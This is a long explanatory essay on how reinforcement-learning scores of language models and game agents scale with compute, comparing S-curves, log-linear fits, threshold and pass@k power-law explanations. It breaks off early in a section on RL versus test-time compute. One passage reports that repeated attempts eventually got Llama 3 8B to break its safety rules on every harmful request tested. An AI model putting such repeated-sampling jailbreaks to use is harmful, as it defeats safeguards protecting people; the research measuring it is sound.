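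The speed k grew with model size, but by less and less, and most of the increase had come by 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first because each step used less compute, so it could take more of them. To test the formula, Tan and colleagues fitted it to the models up to 32 billion parameters and predicted how fast the largest would learn. They also predicted the rest of each run from its early steps, and reported an R² above 0.99 for both kinds of forecast. The formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, equally well, although the largest of these peaked at a pass rate of about 50%, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen model.

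If Khatri and colleagues' results are typical, this formula must fail at very high compute, because it has no ceiling below a pass rate of 100%. Tan and colleagues' best model stopped far short of 100%, so their data cannot show whether it does. Their results do show that a high R² is weak evidence for a particular formula, since almost any smoothly rising formula with two or three adjustable constants will fit a smoothly rising curve. A straight line, an S-curve and a power law in the error have all achieved R² values above 0.99 on data of this kind, but their predictions differ greatly after a few more tenfold increases in compute.

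Tan and colleagues also tested models on subjects that the training did not cover. Scores on other mathematics tests, from school problems to the AIME, improved steadily with RL compute. In the same runs, coding and science scores barely moved, and the larger models became worse at a set of logic puzzles.

### Spending the same compute differently

The total compute in a run is the number of problems per step, times the attempts per problem, times the number of steps, so the same total can be divided into many small steps or a few large ones. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes from a different group from the one that extended the Qwen3-14B runs. It used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find the best division for three open models with between 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. It counted compute in attempts because nobody can know in advance how long a model's answers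 will become.

The researchers varied the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 2,048 and, for each setting, fitted an S-curve to the pass rate on held-out problems. Runs with few attempts per problem improved fast and then levelled off early. Runs with more attempts started slowly but kept improving for longer. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts also grew, until it stopped at 512 on a set of fairly easy problems, where going up to 2,048 brought no further gain. On hard problems, which the starting model almost never solved, the best number stopped growing sooner.

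The best score available at each budget therefore traces the upper edge of a family of S-curves. A developer who adjusts the settings at each scale can follow this edge and keep improving after a run with fixed settings would have flattened. That supports the idea that a long straight line, such as OpenAI's, could be made of several shorter curves. But the upper edge also flattened in these experiments, which kept the model and the set of problems fixed. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues reduced the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of attempts fell to 256, and larger numbers led to overfitting, in which the model improves on the training problems but gets worse on new ones.

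Tan and colleagues found that models tolerated more repetition. With the total number of training examples held constant, reusing each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but reusing each one 100 times caused overfitting. Both results imply that a ceiling can come from having too few problems as well as from the model. A shortage of problems may partly explain Khatri and colleagues' 65% ceiling, because they used their extra compute to repeat the same set.

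To fit the IsoCompute curves, Cheng, Xie and colleagues kept only the points at which the pass rate reached a new high, since a developer could always go back to an earlier, better version of the model. This is reasonable for finding the best use of a budget, but it removes any temporary decline from the data before fitting, so the curves look smoother than the training was. They also had to find a different recipe for each kind of problem first. Two standard stabilising terms improved the results on easy problems but made training unstable on hard ones.

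### Scores that don't rise smoothly

All of these studies measure a pass rate over hundreds of problems. RL researchers had already met a harder version of the measurement problem in training agents to play video games. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) pointed out in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* that an agent's average score in a game may not improve smoothly with compute, even if its learning does.

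Their example was StarPilot, a shooting game in which the agent earns 1 point for each enemy destroyed and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The average score rises unevenly with skill because of how the designers set the points.

Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the score with a measure they called intrinsic performance, the least compute with which a model in the same family, whatever its size, can reach the same score. If the least compute needed to average 15 points is 10^13 FLOP, then every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^13 FLOP. On this measure, the learning curves followed smooth power laws in model size and in the amount of play, after an initial phase that did not fit. The pattern held across three Procgen games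 (simple video games with randomly generated levels), a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a handwritten-digit recognition task.

Intrinsic performance is useful for choosing the size of a model, but it can't predict what score more compute will produce. The best agents at each level of compute fall on a straight line by definition, since compute is on both axes.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a way around this in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They trained small neural networks instead of language models, using StarPilot and Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. They measured skill by adapting the Elo rating from chess. Every trained agent played the same 1,024 versions of the game, and for each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a version counted as the winner. They calculated the ratings from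 the resulting win rates, with a randomly acting agent set at zero.

The Elo ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, by about 241 points per tenfold increase in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. These gains imply that an agent would beat one trained with a tenth as much compute in about 80% of versions of StarPilot and 78% of versions of Craftax. Average scores were much worse for forecasting. In StarPilot, a straight line fitted them well but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it did not fit them.

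Zheng and colleagues fitted the line to runs between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP, then trained agents with 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP to test it. No other study discussed here tested its formula so far beyond the fitted range.

| Game | FLOP | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Error in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10^18 | 1,152 | 1,111 | +6 points |
| StarPilot | 10^19 | 1,393 | 1,312 | +11 points |
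| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043 | 2,088 | −6 points |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,267 | 2,186 | +11 points |

At 10^19 FLOP, a hundred times the largest fitted budget, both agents fell about 80 Elo points below the forecast, or roughly a third of what one tenfold increase should add. Zheng and colleagues treat this as a success, and it is a fairly good result for so long an extrapolation. But a bending curve would also fall below the forecast. At 10^18 FLOP, the Craftax agent with the model size that their formula recommended had a rating of 2,063, so the last tenfold increase added 123 points instead of 224. In StarPilot, the same comparison gives 210 instead of 241. Poorly chosen settings at 10^19 FLOP could also explain the shortfall, since Zheng and colleagues could train only one configuration there, with ten repeats.

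Zheng and colleagues also found irregularities at small scale. In Craftax, a larger model beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and beat it again at 10^15. They think the agents were learning to enter a dungeon at that stage and, in doing so, stopped fighting enemies, which they had already learned to do. The researchers conclude that a single scaling law may not hold for every RL task.

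A steady rise in Elo rating, which measures how often one agent beats another, is compatible with an abrupt rise in the score that people care about. The Craftax agent trained with 10^19 FLOP reached 54.0% on that game's standard benchmark, compared with the previous best published result of 20.6%. It played about 34 times as many frames of the game as the earlier agent. Yet its Elo rating was slightly below the smooth forecast.

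### The tested range

The table sets out how far each group extended a formula beyond the data behind it.

| Study | Data behind the fit | Furthest test | Factor beyond the fit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion model | 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 2 | Close to the S-curve |
| Khatri and colleagues, Scout | Up to 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 | Close to the S-curve |
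| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 200 steps | 350 steps | Nearly 2 in GPU-hours | Straight line for mathematics, S-curve for the mixed run |
| Tan and colleagues | Models up to 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters | 2.25 in model size | Close to the power law |
| Zheng and colleagues, game agents | 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP | 100 | Elo about 80 points below the straight line |

For language models, the longest single run covers RL compute from 1,500 to 100,000 GPU-hours, just under two tenfold increases. The furthest forecast went to 2.8 times the compute at the top of the fitted range. Developers make much larger increases than that between models. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, and Khatri and colleagues cite a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. None of these studies fitted a curve to a language model's RL run and checked it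 at ten times the compute.

Within the tested range, no stable language-model run rose far above its forecast, and the surprises were mostly shortfalls or collapses. This is evidence against a jump when the recipe stays fixed and compute grows two- or threefold. It is much weaker evidence about the tenfold increases with new recipes that developers actually make. The evidence also comes mostly from mathematics, with some coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues leave training on longer tasks, in which a model acts over many turns, to future work. Success on such tasks may depend on a chain of separate skills, as it does in Craftax, so a formula that works for single mathematics answers may not carry over.

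## Does the return to RL compute depend on the model it starts from?

Most of the controlled experiments started from a model that someone else had pretrained, so the researchers could measure what RL added but could not vary the starting model much. Developers change both the starting model and the amount of RL. If OpenAI did so between o1 and o3, the long straight line on its chart combines the effects of more RL and a better starting model.

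Shen and colleagues separated the two effects by running every stage of training themselves, dozens of times. This would cost too much with large language models, so they trained small models to play chess.

### Chess models trained like language models

Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on games people played on Lichess in 2022. They encoded each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81 and trained the models to predict the next token. The pretraining runs ranged from about 200 million to about 52 billion tokens.

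The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 33,000 chess puzzles with written-out reasoning. The reasoning listed several ways the game might continue, without using words, and the model then had to choose the best one. In the RL stage, the model attempted each puzzle eight times and earned a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution.

They ran RL on models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, each pretrained on several amounts of data, for 36 combinations in all. The score was pass@1 on 554 test puzzles of intermediate difficulty. They measured compute in FLOP, counting 10 per parameter for each RL token and 6 for each pretraining token. RL takes more because the model has to generate the token and a reference copy has to evaluate it before the model can learn from it.

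### The joint law

Shen and colleagues summarized the 36 runs in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log10(C / C_ref)

R, C and C_ref mean the same as in the simpler log-linear formula, with C_ref set at 10^20 FLOP, the top of the fitted range. L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. The function f gives the score at 10^20 FLOP of RL compute, and g gives the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute. Both depend on the starting model, whereas they were fixed numbers in the simpler formula.

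If two models receive the same RL compute, the one with the lower pretraining loss almost always scores higher. The rank correlation between loss and score has a magnitude of 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10^20, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly. By the fitted formula, a model with a loss of 0.50 scores about 24% at 10^20 FLOP, and a model with a loss of 0.48 scores about 30%. A similar fit to the scores before RL puts the same two models at about 10% and 13%, so RL widened an existing gap.

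The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute rises with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. The best fit also includes model size, which matters less. Shen and colleagues refitted the formula four times, leaving out one model size each time. In these fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised the gain by 1.6 to 1.9 points, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

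They also tested how well the formula predicts runs that they had left out of the fit.

| Runs left out | Pretraining loss | Typical error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| One run at a time | Measured | 1.0 point |
| One run at a time | Predicted from size and tokens | 1.9 points |
| All 20-million runs | Predicted | 1.3 points |
| All 50-million runs | Predicted | 1.6 points |
| All 200-million runs | Predicted | 1.7 points |
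| All 680-million runs | Predicted | 4.8 points |

The largest error came from predicting the biggest model from the smaller ones, which is the kind of prediction a developer would want. Shen and colleagues expect errors at least this large for models with more than 680 million parameters.

The formula also predicts a run's general level better than the shape of its curve. When the researchers had to predict the loss too, a flat line at the run's own average score would have fitted the typical left-out run better than the predicted curve. They point out that some runs barely improved during RL, which makes this comparison harsh, but the evidence on slopes is still weaker than the evidence on levels.

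Like the simpler formula, the joint law gives scores above 100% if extended far enough. With very little RL compute, it can also give a score below the model's pre-RL score, so Shen and colleagues used that score as a floor when they searched for good recipes. They present the law as a local approximation and warn against reading it as evidence that RL gains are unbounded.

### The same test with mathematical text

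Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with an ordinary language model of about 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web text, and saved 14 versions along the way, the earliest after 10 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each version on worked solutions and trained it with up to 3,000 steps of RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems.

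The pattern was the same on 500 held-out problems. Versions with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. But all 14 versions came from one pretraining run at one size, so the test can't separate the effect of model size from other factors. The pretraining text also closely matched the RL problems, so ten times as much general text might increase that gain less.

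Tan and colleagues' experiments with much larger models are better evidence on the effect of size. Learning speed k rose more and more slowly with model size N, and they fitted it as k = K_max / (1 + N_0 / N), where K_max is the upper limit on k and N_0 is the size at which k reaches half that limit. In the chess formula, the gain keeps growing with the logarithm of model size. The two formulas give similar predictions for small models but diverge for very large ones, where neither group has data.

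### Why a better start can steepen the line, or flatten it

A log-linear curve approximates the middle of an S-curve. Shen and colleagues worked out that the S-curve's slope at any point is proportional to the share of the total gain the model has already made, multiplied by the points it has left to gain. The slope is therefore small near the start, largest halfway up and small again near the ceiling. At the halfway point, it is proportional to the distance from the starting score to the ceiling.

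So a better starting model could steepen the line simply by raising the ceiling. The 20-million-parameter models support this explanation. Only these models trained long enough to show signs of leveling off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. Measuring the ceilings of the larger models would have taken about ten times as much RL compute per run.

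The same reasoning explains why a better start sometimes makes RL look less useful, as it did on the easy chess puzzles. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports a similar pattern on synthetic problems of adjustable length. RL helped most, by more than 22 points of pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, when pretraining had included a limited share of problems with 7 to 10 operations. When pretraining already covered much of the middle range, RL added little. I think this is consistent with the chess result, because both fit an S-curve whose slope depends on where the model is on it.

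RL can also fail entirely if the starting model can't yet combine the skills a task requires. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on tasks that combine several simple skills. Some versions performed each skill reliably on its own but never produced a complete solution during training, and RL did not improve them. After a modest amount of supervised practice at combining the skills, RL produced large gains. The failed runs would be flat on a chart of score against RL compute.

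It is also not obvious which of two models is the better starting point for RL. Qu cites Kang and colleagues, who found that models with higher scores after fine-tuning could end up with lower scores after identical RL. Pass@k with a large k predicted the outcome better. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) applied RL to models saved partway through pretraining and also found that a higher pass@k before RL generally meant a higher pass@k after it. In the chess experiments, the score before RL was also a noisier guide to a model's quality than the pretraining loss.

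The number of pretraining tokens is only a rough proxy for what the model learned from them. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how RL improves mathematical reasoning, found the largest gains when RL steered the model towards reasoning patterns it had already seen in pretraining, which isn't possible if the pretraining data lacked those patterns. Models from different families can also respond differently to the same training. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, the two models' scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions.

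### How much compute should go to RL?

If the starting model matters this much, a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between improving it and running more RL. Shen and colleagues compared the combinations of pretraining and RL they had trained and picked the highest-scoring one at each total budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of the compute in these combinations rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. RL on a weak model was a poor use of a small budget, but at larger budgets more pretraining brought smaller improvements and RL became the better use of additional compute.

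They then used the joint law to predict results for recipes they had not trained, covering 13 model sizes, 260 budgets and about 400 ways of splitting each budget. The best RL share rose with the budget, from about 20% where a 50-million-parameter model was the best choice to about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model was. The predicted score hardly changes near the best split, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the range of nearly optimal shares also rose with the budget.

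An RL share of 28% means that RL uses roughly 40% as much compute as pretraining. Khatri and colleagues estimated 3.75% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Shen and colleagues say their numbers are not quantitative predictions for language models, which have much larger vocabularies and need world knowledge, so the gap doesn't show that DeepSeek used too little compute for RL.

The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also depends on the metric. For all but the smallest of the four models, pass@16 almost stayed the same during RL and sometimes fell slightly, and extra pretraining often raised it more than extra RL did. A developer who plans to run many attempts per problem might therefore favor pretraining.

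### Dividing a fixed RL budget

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divided the RL compute budget into search (generating attempts), learning (updating the model) and feedback (scoring the attempts). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Larger models use more compute per token, so at the same budget the 7-billion-parameter model got about a fifth as many update steps as the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

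With the 3-billion-parameter model and simple rules for scoring answers, the best runs spent about 72% of their compute on learning. With a process reward model, a second language model that scores each step of the reasoning, the best runs spent about 44% to 45%.

Much of this difference may come from the accounting. Shen and colleagues assume that generating or scoring a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes 6. If the model also learns once from each token it generates, then with Wilhelm and Kao's adjustment for LoRA, a model whose feedback requires no compute uses about 72% of its compute for learning, almost regardless of the other settings. If a 7-billion-parameter reward model scores the attempts of the 3-billion-parameter model, the learning share falls to about 43%. The reported optima are close to these shares, which were calculated without any optimization.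 Wilhelm and Kao caution that the lower share doesn't show that models trained with process rewards need less learning.

The best setting also depended on the measure of success. Accuracy on two mathematics tests was mostly highest with the most updates, while scores from a model that judged the quality of the reasoning were highest at a middle setting. But the differences were small. The best accuracies for the five kinds of reward ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 questions, where sampling error is about 2 points. When Wilhelm and Kao pooled their first set of runs, a formula without the split predicted left-out runs better than any formula that included it. Their results are a good reason to report how a run divided its compute, but they don't identify a best division.

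### What a changing slope means for forecasts

The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute depends on the training recipe and the starting model, so the 16 points per tenfold that Ord read from both of OpenAI's RL charts may not hold for the next model. RL on a better pretrained model usually starts from a higher score, and each tenfold increase in compute may also raise the score by more.

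The chess results give a rough idea of the size of the effect. If a developer increases pretraining tokens and RL compute tenfold together, starting from 10^20 FLOP of RL, the steeper slope in the joint law adds about 1.7 points to the score, on top of the ordinary gain from more RL and the higher starting level. After a hundredfold increase in both, it adds about 7 points, because the steeper slope then applies to two tenfold increases in RL compute. If the law held that far, which nobody has tested, scores plotted against RL compute on a logarithmic axis would curve upward instead of following a straight line, at least until they neared a ceiling.

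This kind of acceleration is gradual, since the slope grows only with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. The change in level could surprise an outside forecaster more. In the earlier example, a small drop in pretraining loss, from 0.50 to 0.48, added 6 points at the same RL compute. On a chart of performance against RL compute alone, this would look like a jump above the old line. A forecaster who knew the new model's pretraining loss could have predicted much of the jump, but developers of frontier models rarely publish that number.

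## Why do such different systems give a straight line on a logarithmic axis?

Performance plotted against the logarithm of compute has given a straight line for language models that solve mathematics problems, small chess models, and game-playing agents with Elo ratings. A straight line also appears when a trained model makes more attempts at the same problem, with no further training. These systems have little in common, so the line probably comes more from general properties of curves and averages than from a single law of learning. The explanations below give nearly the same curve inside the measured range, but they imply different results from the next tenfold increase in compute.

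### The middle of an S-curve

In Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped law, the score is R0 + (A − R0) × q, where q is the share of the total gain that the model has made so far. If x stands for B × ln(C / C_mid), then q = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and close to the midpoint this expands to:

q = 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + …

The expansion has no x² term, because the curve is symmetric around its midpoint, and this is why its middle looks so straight. Dropping the x³ term and converting from natural to base-10 logarithms, which multiplies the slope by 2.303, gives:

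R(C) ≈ (R0 + A)/2 + 0.58 × B × (A − R0) × log10(C / C_mid)

So the gain per tenfold increase in GPU-hours at the midpoint is 0.58 × B × (A − R0). The S-curve that Cheng and colleagues fitted to their mathematics run on the 2024 AIME has a start of 14.3%, a ceiling of 36.1% and a B of 1.23, which gives a gain of 15 points. The straight line they fitted to the same data has a slope of 13 points. For their mixed run of mathematics and coding, the S-curve gives 29 points and the straight line 22. The straight lines are flatter because they average the steep middle of the curve with its gentler ends.

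A well-chosen straight line matches the S-curve to within about 1% of the total gain while q goes from 20% to 80%. Over that range, compute grows by a factor of 16^(1/B), which is only about 4 for the B of 1.92 in Khatri and colleagues' standard recipe. An S-curve can therefore explain the short straight lines from single runs, but not, by itself, one as long as OpenAI's.

Shen and colleagues used the same kind of expansion for their chess runs, most of which covered only the early part of the curve. The x² term reappears there, so a straight line is accurate over a shorter range.

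The direction of the error depends on where the data stop. Take an invented curve with R0 = 10%, A = 70% and B = 1. A line tangent to the curve at a score of 16% predicts 28% after another tenfold increase in compute, but the model reaches 42%. A line tangent at the midpoint, 40%, predicts 75% after a tenfold increase and 109% after a hundredfold increase, but the model reaches 65% and 69%. So scores on an ordinary S-curve can exceed a forecast made from early data, although forecasts made from later data will be too high.

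Whether a line bends also depends on the scale of the score. The Elo ratings of Zheng and colleagues' game agents have no upper limit, so their line need not level off. In StarPilot, each tenfold increase in training compute C adds 241 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 4. The win rate against that opponent is then 1 / (1 + (C_opp / C)^0.6), where C_opp is the opponent's training compute. This is Khatri and colleagues' S-curve with a ceiling of 100% and B = 0.6, so the same agents follow a straight line in Elo and an S-curve in win rate.

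### A test as a collection of thresholds

A benchmark score can rise smoothly even if the model learns each problem abruptly, depending on how much training each problem needs. Suppose each of 100 problems has a threshold, an amount of RL compute below which the model always fails and above which it always succeeds. The thresholds lie between 1,000 and 10 million GPU-hours, a range of four tenfold increases, and are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each is about 10% higher than the one before. Every tenfold increase in compute then passes 25 thresholds and raises the score by 25 points, one point at a time.

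Suppose instead that 60 of the thresholds lie between 200,000 and 250,000 GPU-hours and the other 40 are spread evenly over the whole range.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Score with evenly spaced thresholds | Score with 60 thresholds clustered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 20% |
| 200,000 | 57% | 23% |
| 250,000 | 59% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 10,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

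The model learns each problem in the same way in both columns. In the last column, a forecaster with data up to 100,000 GPU-hours would see a perfectly straight line, with a gain of 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute and no sign of a coming jump. They would predict 30% at a million GPU-hours, which is 60 points too low.

If each problem goes from unsolved to solved at some threshold of compute, the score at compute C is the share of problems with thresholds below C, and the slope is the density of thresholds at C. Thresholds spread evenly along the logarithmic axis give a straight line, and a bell-shaped spread gives an S-curve. Even if the model improved gradually on each problem, the score would rise in a nearly straight line wherever the thresholds were evenly spread.

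Real tasks do have widely spread thresholds. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated logic puzzles in which a model reads a set of facts and rules and picks the one statement that follows from them. They controlled the depth of the proof (the number of reasoning steps) and the kinds of logical rule involved. The number of RL steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the depth. With simple "if-then" rules, the exponent was 1.05, so doubling the depth took about twice as many RL steps. With the richest set of rules, it was 2.60, so doubling the depth took about six times as many.

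By this law, a test with equal numbers of puzzles at depths 2, 4, 8 and 16 would have thresholds evenly spaced in log compute. If the test instead had equal numbers at every depth from 1 to 20, the thresholds would be closer together at greater depths. With the exponent of 2.60, a model with enough training for depth 20 would score 100% on this second test, a model with a tenth of that training about 40%, and one with a hundredth about 15%. This curve bends sharply upward on a logarithmic axis. The model's progress in depth follows the same law in both tests, so the difference in shape comes from the test designer's choice of problems.

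Wang and colleagues measured training in steps. Deeper puzzles probably need longer answers, so the exponents would be higher if training were measured in FLOP. Their puzzles are also synthetic, and nobody can tell the depth of an AIME problem just by reading it, as they can with these puzzles. Still, the threshold model is the simplest account of how a line could stay straight over several orders of magnitude. But it can fit any rising curve, since every such curve corresponds to some spread of thresholds, so it gives a forecast only if someone has measured where the remaining thresholds are.

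### Trying the same problem many times

For repeated attempts, researchers can measure the spread directly. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 attempts at each problem from several models and plotted pass@k. On many tasks it rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of k. On a set of real software bugs, an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, an average gain of about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts.

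A straight line is at first surprising, because no single problem gives one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. On a logarithmic axis for k, the chance of solving the problem stays near zero until k approaches 1/p, then rises to almost one. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance takes about 22 times as many attempts, so each problem has a soft threshold near k = 1/p.

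Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what happens when many such problems are averaged. Let f(p) be the density of problems with single-attempt success rate p. The share still unsolved after k attempts is:

U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

For large k, only problems with p below about 1/k are likely to remain unsolved, so only the density near zero matters. If f(p) is close to c × p^(b−1) there, the integral is approximately c × Γ(b) × k^(−b), where b and c are constants and Γ(b) depends only on b. The average failure rate therefore falls as a power law even though each problem's failure rate falls exponentially, because a few very hard problems account for most of the remaining failures. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average also requires this kind of density.

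The step from here to a straight line is short. When b is small, k^(−b) is approximately 1 − b × ln k, so the unsolved share falls, and the solved share rises, in proportion to the logarithm of k. In the extreme case of b = 0, success rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many problems between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 10% and 100%. If the rates cover exactly that range, from 0.01% to 100%, the integral gives these scores:

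| Attempts per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share solved at least once | 11% | 32% | 56% | 80% | 98% |

The gain in the middle is about 24 points per tenfold increase, almost the same as in the threshold example, even though the model learns nothing between attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the argument on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests, where success meant getting a model to break its safety rules. Individual problems and requests both followed exponentials. One exception to the power law supports the explanation. Attackers eventually succeeded with every request to Llama 3 8B, so there was no group of extremely hard requests, and the average success rate rose faster than a power law. Brown and colleagues also report that their power-law formula fits poorly when a Llama model of the same size writes formal proofs.

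Repeated sampling allows firmer conclusions about the next tenfold increase than the threshold model does. If the model stays fixed and its attempts are independent, the average success rate can't rise faster than the success rate on a single problem. Going from 10% to 90% therefore always takes at least 22 times as many attempts, which rules out a step like the one in the clustered example. The curve can also level off early. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models, which had seen little code in training, on programming contest problems, and none solved any in 10,000 attempts.

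A better model can still jump above an older model's line. Brown and colleagues found that models from the same family have curves of similar shape, shifted sideways on the logarithmic axis. Moving to a stronger model therefore has roughly the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by a constant.

The straight line also depends on a reliable checker. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B's pass@k rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. When Brown and colleagues used majority votes or a scoring model to pick one answer, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

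### Choosing between strategies

RL changes the model, so repeated sampling does not directly explain RL curves. Cheng and colleagues offer a theory of training in which a model first picks a reasoning strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. In this theory, RL makes the strategies that lead to correct answers more probable. Their measurements partly fit the theory, since the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL.

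Their theorems about compute depend on strong assumptions:

- The model trains on a single problem.
- The model has already learned to carry out valid strategies, so from then on only its choice of strategy changes. Training time stands in for compute.
- All valid strategies are equally likely at that point, and so are all invalid ones.
- Training does not change how well the model carries out strategies on the test problems, and every test problem benefits from the shift in strategy.
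- The penalty for moving away from the original model is almost zero.

Under these assumptions, the probability π of choosing a valid strategy rises at a rate proportional to π² × (1 − π)². Progress is slow at first, when the model rarely picks a valid strategy, and slow again at the end, when it rarely picks an invalid one. Cheng and colleagues prove that while π rises from a to b, both an S-curve and a straight line in log compute approximate the test score with an error of order (b − a)², so halving the interval cuts the error to about a quarter.

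The size of the error is less clear. The main text gives a bound below 1% for intervals of up to 30 percentage points, but the appendix gives a few percentage points. For a rise in π from 65% to 95%, the appendix's bounds are 4.90 points for the S-curve and 1.75 for the straight line. These are worst-case limits, and the actual error can be much smaller. For a rise from 30% to 60%, one of the cases that Cheng and colleagues plot, solving the equation gives a curve that stays within about 0.3 points of a straight line.

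The bigger limitation is that the 30% is a rise in π, not in compute. In the cases they plot, π starts at 10%. Going from 30% to 60% then takes only about 1.5 times as much compute, and going from 65% to 95% about 2.4 times as much. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over such a short range. The theorems justify fitting a line to part of a run but do not explain a line that lasts for two or four tenfold increases in compute.

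The same equation may still help explain the longer lines. The table shows its solution for problems with different starting chances of a valid strategy.

| Starting chance of a valid strategy | Compute needed to reach 50% (relative) | Extra compute needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 190% |
| 1% | 8 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 76 | 1% |

A problem that the model initially has a 0.1% chance of solving improves very little for a long time, then goes from rarely solved to usually solved almost at once, much like a problem in the threshold model. Its threshold is roughly inversely proportional to its starting chance. If a training set contains many problems whose starting chances are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, their thresholds are too, and the average score follows a long straight line.

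This extension is speculative. It assumes that training on one problem doesn't help with others, but developers use RL because it does help with new problems. It also ignores the role of luck in real training. If a model has a 0.1% chance of success and makes 16 attempts at a time, it will usually fail every attempt and learn nothing from that step.

### Reading a good fit

For a pass rate, the slope of a straight line measures how many more problems the model can solve, on average, with each tenfold increase in compute. The line can't show whether the model learned to solve those problems gradually or abruptly. When the extra compute goes into more attempts, it also can't show whether the model learned anything.

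We also learn little about the ceiling from a good fit. Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the LiveCodeBench scores from the first 200 steps of their mathematics run. The best fit had a ceiling of 100%, the highest value they allowed, and a midpoint at about 20,000 steps, a hundred times as many as the data covered. The early scores were compatible with almost any later course.

Success rates on individual problems contain more information than their average. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the distribution of these rates and used it to calculate how pass@k would grow. On synthetic data, their estimates of the power law's exponent had about a tenth of the error of a curve fitted to the averages, and they could match its accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less compute. RL forecasters could try something similar. If thresholds depend on starting chances, the 60 clustered problems in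 the earlier example would be visible long before the step as a large group with similar, very low success rates.

Finding such a group takes many attempts. Cheng and colleagues calculate that even 1,024 failures in a row only show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 0.29%. Any cluster of problems harder than that would look the same as problems the model can't solve at all.

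## What does another tenfold of RL compute cost, and what does it buy compared with longer thinking?

On OpenAI's AIME charts, ten times as much RL compute raised the score about as much as letting the model think three times as long. Developers pay for RL once but for longer thinking every time the model is used, so RL was cheap while it took up a tiny part of the training budget. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much people will use the model and whether longer thinking could reach the same score at all.

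### Ord's exchange rate

In his October 2025 essay, Ord reads OpenAI's o1 chart as showing an RL line about half as steep as the test-time line, so the same improvement takes about twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much test-time compute (two tenfold increases) or 10,000 times as much RL compute (four).

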